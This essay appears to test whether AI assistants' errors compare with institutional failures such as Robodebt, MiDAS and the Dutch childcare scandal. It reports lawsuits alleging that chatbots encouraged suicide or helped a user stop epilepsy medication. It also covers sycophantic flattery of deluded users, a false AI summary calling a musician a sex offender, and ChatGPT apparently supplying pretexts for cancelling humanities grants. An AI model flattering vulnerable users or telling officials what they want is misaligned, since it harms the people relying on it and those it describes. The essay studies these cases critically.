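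Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California court that October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

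Chatbots may also prevent injuries, but prevented injuries don't lead to lawsuits or case reports. Chen and colleagues looked for both harms and benefits in a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, and 17 percent of those patients used it. The chatbot usually included warnings when it mentioned medicines, but recommended diagnostic tests freely.

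Treatment shifted in the same direction. Among patients with access, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87 percent, and the share who had diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of worse health in the short term. The drop in prescriptions could be an improvement, since doctors are known to overprescribe some of the medicines involved, such as antibiotics. But some patients may have needed the prescriptions they didn't get. Patients with access also said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. The researchers do not say whether the patients were better off overall.

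Google offered 5,960 American adults a place in a randomised study of AI agents that help people prepare for a medical appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) found that people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a plain chatbot. Both groups used AI, so the study shows that one design was better than another. Feeling prepared also doesn't mean that people were healthier.

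In both studies the patients were preparing to see a doctor, who could correct a bad suggestion. The risk is greater for someone deciding whether to see a doctor at all, and Bean and colleagues found no benefit from using chatbots for that decision. The net effect of chatbots on health could still be positive, especially for people who can't easily get medical care, but none of these studies measures it.

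### People in crisis

The most serious allegations concern suicide and psychosis. Plaintiffs have filed dozens of lawsuits that link such cases to AI assistants, as Hilbert (2026) writes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, its service where users talk to invented characters. In 2025 the judge let the case go ahead and treated the chatbot as a product, so that its maker could be liable for defects in it. She was "not prepared to hold" "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, as the company had argued. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

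People were still suing OpenAI in late 2026. A Canadian mother sued in June, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, which he survived (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs in such cases, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

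Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation, according to *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026). Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes a gunman who exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before killing two people at Florida State University. If the chatbot contributed to the attack, it harmed people who had no part in the conversation.

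All of these are accusations, and legal complaints give only one side's account. Proving that a chatbot caused a death will also be hard, since some people turn to chatbots because they are already in crisis. The deaths should still be included, but as alleged rather than established harms from AI while the court cases are unfinished.

### Unreliable, or working as designed

Even if the plaintiffs are right about what happened, these cases may not belong in an argument about unreliable AI. A chatbot could contribute to a death because a safeguard failed, or because the company built it to be flattering and hard to stop using.

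OpenAI's own account fits the first explanation. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. People who confide in a chatbot for weeks are therefore likely to have weaker protection than people who ask it one question.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a safeguard could also fail in a single exchange. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the description gave only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal test results, which made the patient no safer, it appeared in none of the 16. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal patients, it appeared for only four, and it was less dependable in some of the more serious cases.

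Many plaintiffs blame the chatbot's design. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother has sued, blaming her daughter's death on how the chatbot was built. Meyer focuses on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. She cites research in which sycophantic chatbots changed people's perceptions and behaviour for the worse, although people preferred them and were more likely to plan to use them again. A company that removed the flattery might therefore lose customers. A chatbot that tells a deluded person how perceptive they are may be reliably doing what its training rewarded.

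Plaintiffs also have a legal reason to blame a failure on design. Hilbert discusses a case against social media companies in which the judge held that federal law protects their decisions about publishing other people's content, but not their decisions about product design. The jury found against Meta and Google. The wording of a complaint is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong.

The two explanations also overlap. How much developers test a safeguard in long conversations is a design decision. Even hallucination is partly a matter of choice, because developers decide whether to pursue high scores on benchmarks that reward guessing. Meyer quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a model that answered only when it was completely sure would lack "the magic that people like so much".

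Anyone defending the argument by excluding every harm that comes from design would also have to exclude Robodebt, because its software applied the government's rule exactly as written. For a comparison, it is better to call a system unreliable whenever people cannot safely rely on it, whatever the reason, because this definition treats consumer chatbots and government software alike. Under this definition, the deaths count against premise 1 to the extent that the plaintiffs can prove their claims.

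### False statements about people who never used the product

An AI assistant can also harm someone who has never used it. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports the Canadian fiddler's claim that Google's AI summary falsely described him as being on the national sex offender registry, with convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child, and assault causing bodily harm. He found out in December 2025, when a First Nation near Halifax cancelled one of his concerts because of the summary.

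MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for C$1.5 million, but the suit ended with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July, so no court ruled on whether Google was liable. Schneier and Sanders (2026) wrote about the case in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* while it was still open. They think companies should be liable for what their chatbots say, even if that makes some AI services unprofitable, because liability would push Google to make errors like this one very rare.

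The harm to MacIsaac is a clear case of unreliability, whereas the deaths may have been due to the assistants' design. Premise 2 doesn't help him, because although anyone who reads a summary can check it, the person it describes can't make them do so and usually won't know who has read it. The concert's organisers told MacIsaac why they had cancelled, but an employer who rejected an applicant after reading a false summary probably wouldn't give the reason.

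Similar suits are continuing in the United States. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to end a defamation case brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of another case proceed. In that case James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google stated he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

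Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in an amended complaint filed in October, Keene accuses Google of publishing false claims about him until at least late September, long after he had told the company they were wrong. Keene has not proved any of this. If he does, it will show that he, like the publishers in the Munich case, could not protect himself just by finding and reporting the error.

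### A tiny share of a billion users

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that serious cases are a tiny share of use. Hundreds of millions of people ask about their health each week, while lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns number in the dozens. Many people who get a poor answer ignore it or see a doctor anyway. Premise 1 is also only that errors *mostly* cost each user little money, which these cases don't contradict.

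The reply is right about the typical user, but it doesn't show that the total harm is small. Suppose that wrong answers seriously harmed one in a million of the 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. That would be 230 people a week, or about 12,000 a year. That rate is invented, and the true one could be far lower or higher. Lawsuits could not reveal it, because most of those people would never connect the harm to the answer. Hilbert calculates from OpenAI's figures that about 630,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though that does not mean ChatGPT harmed them.

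A more accurate version of premise 1 would be that most errors by AI assistants do users little harm, while a few may injure or kill people or ruin their reputations. That version is easier to defend but supports the argument less. The usual comparison is between an ordinary chatbot mistake, such as the wrong fare rule that Moffatt received, and one of the worst mistakes ever made by a government. It would be fairer to compare the ordinary mistakes of both, and separately the worst mistakes of both.

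## Errors built into benefit systems

The case for premise 3 rests mostly on three benefit system failures: Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, and Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS. These are among the worst of their kind, so they show how bad an institutional error can get. They are poor evidence of how often errors get that bad, because nobody counts the benefit errors that an office fixes after a phone call.

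### How Robodebt created debts

Most Australian benefits for people of working age shrink as a person's earnings in each fortnight rise, and recipients report those earnings as they go. The tax office instead records the total that each employer paid someone over a year or a spell of employment. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to compare these totals with what recipients had reported. Where they didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the department divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

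Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights while earning nothing. They truthfully report zero income each time. The tax office has a record of A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The person therefore appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight for which they reported zero income.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's income test. Take a simplified test that lets people earn A$100 a fortnight freely and then removes 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The calculation is

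(A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 × 13 fortnights = A$2,600.

So a person who owes nothing gets a bill for A$2,600. The calculation uses the right yearly income but assigns it to the wrong fortnights, which may be why the method looked reasonable to people who didn't think about it for long. Overestimates in some fortnights can partly offset underestimates in others for someone on benefit all year, but not for someone who claims only while out of work.

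Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the debts were unlawful, was in almost exactly this position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. Her evidence is recounted on Austaxpolicy by Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed benefit records for the later public inquiry. He found that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was less than 3 percent for those on youth payments, about 5 percent for those on the main unemployment benefit, and at most 10 percent for those on parenting payments. More than 80 percent of people with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$200 a fortnight.

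The department had reason to know before it started that averaging produced inaccurate debts. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the figure that staff reached by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the royal commission's findings. Some debts could have differed by only a few dollars, and some recipients really had been overpaid, so the figure doesn't mean that 95 percent of people owed nothing. A later pilot implied that 60 percent of planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to extracts from the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

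### Who had to prove what

Australian officials seldom averaged incomes before 2015, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that the result was about right. When records conflicted, a compliance officer read the file and could demand information from the employer. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, who received a notice of the discrepancy and had to explain it online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't show what they had earned in each fortnight, the department averaged their income and raised a debt, often with a 10 percent penalty, which would increase the bill in the example above to A$2,860.

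Some of the earnings were about five years old, and nobody had told recipients at the time to keep their payslips. A casual worker whose old employer had closed had no power to compel anyone to produce them, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had that power.

The department could then recover the money by deducting repayments from the person's current benefit, starting 28 days after the debt notice if they had not agreed to a plan. For people who had left the benefit system, it could hire debt collectors, or order the tax office to hand over a refund or a bank to hand over savings. Software generated most of those orders too. From 2018 the government could also stop people with these debts from leaving the country, and the minister who approved that step wrote, "We can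 go harder with this measure."

In January 2017 a long-serving department employee told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts and that colleagues were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. Alan Tudge, the minister then responsible for the department, took less than 15 minutes to dictate a response, which did not address the incorrect debts.

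### Four sums that reports run together

News reports give very different figures for the size of Robodebt, mainly because they count different things, so the table lists the sums separately. The first three rows come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first class-action settlement. The last row combines the compensation sum from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) with the number of claimants from *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young).

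| What the figure measures | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully asserted | At least A$1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money it collected on those debts | About A$751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2021, including legal costs | A$112 million | About 394,000 |
| Compensation in the second settlement, approved 23 June 2026 | A$475 million | About 125,000 registered |

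The average debt was about A$4,100, of which about A$2,000 was collected. The government had promised to refund all it had collected on averaged debts, and had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement. That settlement mostly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. It came to about A$260 each after A$8.4 million in legal costs.

The second settlement came about because the royal commission, an inquiry with strong legal powers that reported in July 2023, made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2021 the judge had found little evidence that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think of it as a "stuff-up". The new documents supported the much more serious claim that named officials knew it was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court has tried that claim, and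 the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* records that the government settled without admitting liability.

The company that funded the litigation gets A$35 million of the A$475 million. The rest averages about A$3,500 per registered claimant, though few people will get that amount. Those who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving anything more. Others can take A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

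Garbutt-Young also reports that Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to come from adding the two settlements, including costs, to the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, but most of those debts were never owed, so cancelling them cost very little. A better figure for the public cost is the commission's net estimate of A$565 million, which a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. That estimate dates from 2023, so it excludes the second settlement. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion.

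Sources also differ on the number of victims. Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* reports that 526,000 people received demands for money they did not owe. The first class action had about 648,000 members, all of whom had received alarming notices, but roughly 202,000 got nothing from it, mostly because officials had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements rather than by averaging. The court's figure of 433,000 is the safest count of people whose debts came from averaging, though some of them did owe part of the money.

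On these figures, the financial loss per person was smaller than the phrase "ruined lives" suggests. The average of A$2,000, later refunded, is comparable to the losses some people report after following a chatbot's financial advice. Premise 3 therefore also depends on how it affects someone living on benefits to lose A$2,000 and be told by the state that they had cheated it.

### Deaths and distress

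The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the royal commission found that at least three suicides resulted from the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two of the dead were Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. Their mothers gave evidence to the commission and spoke again at the settlement hearing in 2026.

People who wrote to the court about the first settlement described hardship, anxiety and thoughts of suicide, and many were ashamed that the government had branded them "welfare cheats". Only 680 people filed objections, and they had more reason than most to write, so their letters do not represent everyone affected. There seems to be no reliable count of how many recipients became ill.

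The evidence on the deaths is stronger than in most of the lawsuits against chatbot companies, because an independent inquiry examined them and reached a finding. As in those lawsuits, though, cause is hard to establish. A person in serious debt may already have been unwell, and a letter may be one of several reasons for a suicide. The second settlement deals with this by using the test of whether the debt "materially contributed" to the death. People close to the dead person can also claim if the death contributed to a psychiatric illness of their own. Beach wrote that there were "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the debts, but gave no number.

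Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that Tudge did not review the robodebt scheme despite knowing of two possibly related deaths. The departments may have looked into individual cases, but the commission found that no case led to a wider review of how the system raised debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score how likely new ones were to be wrong. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why they had scored highly. For a time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory.

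A high score led only to a check. The ruinous harm came from how officials and judges then interpreted the law. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of a childcare bill, even when the gap was small, the administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and so refused them an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation of the law until October 2019.

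A parliamentary committee condemned the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Its early estimate for compensation was about €500 million, but the estimated cost has since passed €5 billion.

According to Statistics Netherlands, authorities took into care more than 2,000 children of parents affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal from 2015 onwards. The number removed because of the scandal is unknown and could be far lower, though people often cite the 2,000 figure as if it measured this. Many of the families were already poor or in difficulty, and such families are more likely to have children taken into care. In 2022, the agency compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had raised the chance of removal for most of them.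 The comparison can't rule out that debt led to removals in particular families, and some parents say it did.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether they had meant to mislead the agency. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. In some cases the system had created the mismatch by spreading earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, the same error as in Robodebt but over a shorter period.

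The penalties were much harsher than in Australia. The agency demanded repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest, and it took money from wages and tax refunds. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

After two years, the agency reviewed its decisions. Of about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made on its own, 85 percent were wrong. The often-cited figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases. The agency also reviewed roughly 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44 percent of those were wrong.

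If employees wrongly accused people in 44 percent of the cases they handled, the software shouldn't be blamed for every false accusation, since some would probably have happened without it. The 41-point gap suggests that the software made a bad process much worse, but it doesn't measure exactly what automation added, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. The people it had accused then spent years seeking the right to sue for damages, which the state's Supreme Court recognized in 2022. They settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone.

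### Where the harm came from

The similarities between the three systems suggest how they caused harm. A public body applies one rule to a large group and takes money from people before anyone independent has tested the rule. Those people can't leave the system or easily afford the loss, and they complain one by one while it keeps running. Some parts of this account fit the cases better than others.

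Robodebt is the clearest case of a single rule causing errors, as one bad assumption produced hundreds of thousands of bad debts. Software made it practical to apply that assumption widely. According to the commission's report, the department had been reviewing about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year. The original Robodebt plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, or about 14 times as many a year. But the automation was less complete than planned. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

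Applying the same rule to everyone can make errors easier to correct. Because the department had done so and kept records, it could later identify nearly all the people affected and refund them without waiting for complaints. No company could do the same for people who acted on a wrong chatbot answer.

Premise 3 should describe legal force more carefully, because Robodebt decisions had no valid legal basis, as the Federal Court of Australia formally declared. The department still had the practical power to take money first and argue about the law later. Few private companies can empty a bank account based only on their own calculation. Recipients also had no reason to suspect that a government demand was invalid, whereas most people have at least heard that chatbots produce false information.

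The department also pursued former recipients for years after they left the benefit system. People could, in principle, appeal, and some won. The tribunal set averaged debts aside in several decisions in 2016 and 2017, and on 8 March 2017 it concluded that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Victims of institutional errors can therefore have a way to contest them, but the people most likely to be wrongly charged were often the least able to use it.

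The second settlement gives some evidence for that. A well-publicised scheme offered money to everyone eligible, at no cost to them, and only about a third had registered by March 2026. Beach thought it plausible that many class members struggle with officialdom of any kind, though some may have decided that A$1,000 was not worth the trouble. If many people find it too hard to register for compensation, finding five-year-old payslips under threat of a penalty must have been harder.

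Each dollar lost did more damage because the people who lost it were poor, which reflects who benefit systems serve rather than institutions in general. If a tax authority made the same mistake with company directors, it would receive many angry complaints and face better lawyers sooner, but it would probably cause few breakdowns.

All three systems were slow to change, and in Australia the delay was largely deliberate. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to the Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that the way debts were calculated wouldn't change. After the tribunal's decision in March 2017, the government didn't appeal, which would have risked a binding ruling, and continued Robodebt for another two years and eight months. The Attorney-General's Department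 records that officials withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, who was investigating, and that the head of the Department of Human Services decided not to receive a critical report that consultants at PwC had almost finished.

Compensation has been slower still. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. It gives mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, as the start of individually assessed payments.

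These findings support premise 3 as an account of what can happen. They also show that the size of the harm depended on choices that another government might not make. Australia could have kept the software but had an officer phone the employer before raising a debt. The Netherlands could have kept its risk model but reclaimed only the part of the benefit that parents could not justify. These changes would have prevented most of the damage.

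### Were any of these systems AI?

The main objection to citing Robodebt and MiDAS as evidence about unreliable AI is that neither system seems to have been AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, which probably falls outside the EU's legal definition of AI, and MiDAS mostly compared records and applied fixed rules.

A common reply is that the harm came from authority and scale, not the technique, and this argument has considerable merit. If a budgeting app had averaged its users' incomes as Robodebt did, a casual worker would have seen an obviously wrong figure, ignored it and owed nothing. The same arithmetic did enormous damage when a government used it to issue debts. If a language model had produced the A$500 figure, the recipient would have received the same letter and lost the same money.

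That reply depends more on authority than on scale. Google's AI summaries reach far more people in a day than Robodebt did in four years, so premise 3 would also apply to them if scale were enough. It doesn't, because a search summary can't be used to garnish wages the way a government benefit system can.

If the reply is right that the technique is irrelevant, the cases give no special reason to worry about AI. They show the harm done when governments reverse the burden of proof and ignore their own lawyers, which governments did long before they had computers. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often a modern model would be wrong. MiDAS was wrong in 85 percent of the fraud findings it made alone, but a modern model doing the same job might be wrong in 5 percent of cases or in 50. Premise 4, that AI errors now reach official decisions, needs separate evidence. So does the claim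 that they reach those decisions through consultants, for which Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties is the best-known example.

In these cases, only the Dutch risk model involved machine learning. It supports the narrower claim that a learned model can lead officials to suspect people for bad reasons the officials can't see, including nationality. The model did not set the debts. Officials also found many of the families by investigating childcare agencies as a group, so the total number of victims is not a count of the people the model harmed.

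AI might also have done better than the fixed rules. A model trained on real payslips would probably have learned that casual workers' earnings fluctuate, and could have flagged most averaged debts as unsafe. Officials under pressure to find savings might still have ignored those flags, since they had gone ahead despite their own 2014 analysis.

The technique affects how easily outsiders can find an error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated decisions come with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. These remedies would have worked well on Robodebt, because anyone who saw the averaging rule written down could have tested it on a single casual worker. Government lawyers had doubts about the rule from a description alone, before the scheme had raised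 a debt. An expert with full access to a large learned model could not find its mistakes by reading it. They would have to run it on many cases and compare its outputs with the correct answers, and for old benefit claims, establishing the correct answers often requires payslips that nobody kept.

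## Official decisions and advice prepared with chatbots

Two recent cases are better evidence for premise 4, that AI errors now reach official decisions. In both, officials relied on publicly available chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and bad output went into official documents. This counts as harm from the AI errors only if officials would have decided differently without them, and the evidence for that is weaker in both cases than the news coverage suggests.

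### How officials sorted the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work such as historical research, archives and museum exhibitions. In the first three days of April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a New York federal judge's ruling, describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

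In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the awards made since the start of the Biden administration and rated each one's connection with those subjects as high, medium or low, or "N/A" if they saw none.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or reviewed a humanities project. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated N/A. Staff had given 1,162 grants that rating, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a court filing by one of the scholarly bodies that sued.

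Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for all the projects in this table.

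| What the grant was for | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring a house in Albany from the Dutch colonial period | It celebrates the architecture and culture of that period |
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
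| A history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes | It highlights the industry's influence on city officials |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |

Few of these reasons are hallucinations, since they mostly repeat the descriptions. ChatGPT's error was in classification, and the question made that likely. It included the words "at all" and gave no definition. Almost any project about human beings has some link to diversity, so it is hard to call a yes false. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but the vague question alone could explain the answers, and ChatGPT seems to have answered no about 400 times.

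### What the errors changed

Fox combined the grants for which ChatGPT had answered yes with those that staff had flagged, producing a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. The whaling museum's grant was on the list because of ChatGPT's answer. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and spared the grant.

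Most grants that ChatGPT did not flag were cancelled too. The American Council of Learned Societies says that Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed roughly 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and marked them for cancellation unless they suited the administration. About 40 grants survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be kept, so these 40 must have come from the unflagged group, about a tenth of which survived.

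These figures allow a rough estimate of what the AI's answers cost. If about 400 of the 1,162 grants got a no, about 760 got a yes. Had ChatGPT answered no every time, and had the officials spared those grants at the same rate, the number of extra survivors would have been

760 × 0.1 = 76.

Not all of those 76 would be due to mistakes, because Fox wanted many of the yes answers. He considered any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion to be DEI. ChatGPT's mistakes may therefore explain a few dozen of the 1,400 cancellations. The number would be higher if the officials had particularly liked the misclassified projects. They might have liked the Boston Pops recordings, for example, which include many performances of Sousa's patriotic marches.

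Other evidence suggests that the officials would have cancelled most of the grants anyway. On 12 March, the day the officials first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent the leaders a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still unspent, which he thought the government could "presumably" claw back. On 1 April Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare the projects whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

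They didn't need AI to work quickly, either. Reading the 1,162 descriptions at a minute each would have taken one person about 19 hours. ChatGPT's main effect may have been to make the purge look more like a review, by filling a column headed "DEI Rationale".

Some of the worst results came from answers that Fox thought were right. ChatGPT linked DEI to a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana, because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, and testified that the film was "focused on a singular race". He also agreed with its answer about a film on Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labourers. A more accurate model would have kept the whaling museum off the list, but both films would still have been on it. The policy caused that harm, and better AI would have carried it out more efficiently.

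### The ruling and its aftermath

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for their perceived viewpoint or association with the previous administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar traits as criteria. DOGE also had no legal power to cancel the grants.

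None of these grounds requires ChatGPT to have been wrong. The government argued that the court would have to check each grant separately to see whether the DEI label fitted. McMahon replied, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label was enough to end the grant either way. Bloomberg Law's headline, *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026), reflects her tone fairly, but someone who read only the headline might think the use of AI made the cuts illegal.

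The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the sorting. McMahon compared this to the excuse used by the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, "The devil made me do it." She treated the answers as the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She added that lawyers who file cases invented by a chatbot could try the same excuse, but that most have the sense to apologise instead. The Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot.

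The cancelled grants averaged about $70,000, and although many went to organisations, individuals also lost large sums. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, was due to receive $60,000 for a book about a temple theft. She alleges that the agency required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before its start date.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices 13 months after it sent them. Her order doesn't require the government to pay the money immediately. The agency has begun restoring grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's 30 June 2026 entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

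The scholarly bodies have also appealed, over claims that McMahon dismissed earlier. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) announced that an appeals court would hear arguments on 29 May about the closure of NEH offices and programmes. That dispute does not depend on the use of ChatGPT. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that in November the Court rejected a separate case about DEI-related grants that two other agencies had tried to take from University of California researchers.

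### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans. The city's safety advisory group had told Villa not to give Maccabi fans any tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, partly because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

In a written report to the group, the police referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023 that never took place. Someone at the force told inspectors that the reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", according to *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter giving the preliminary views of the chief inspector of constabulary. The chief constable had told both the inspectors and a parliamentary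 committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report.

The order of events matters more here than the error itself.

| October 2025 | What the police and the advisory group did |
|---|---|
| 7th | A police commander briefed the group in person, without any serious inaccuracy of his own |
| 10th | A more senior commander sent the group's chair a letter that exaggerated what Maccabi fans had done in Amsterdam |
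| 16th | Police briefed the group again, without repeating those errors, and the group advised Villa to give visiting fans no tickets |
| 24th | Police gave the group the written report, which contained the invented match |

The group first decided on the ban eight days before it received the report. Cooke writes that some media coverage conflates parts of the evidence, and any story that attributes the original decision to the AI error makes this mistake.

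The invented match could still have had some later influence. The group's chair wanted the written report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the members could in principle have changed their minds on 24 October. The police gave them a false document to help them decide. But a reversal might not have brought the visiting fans back, because Maccabi had announced on 20 October that it would not take any tickets.

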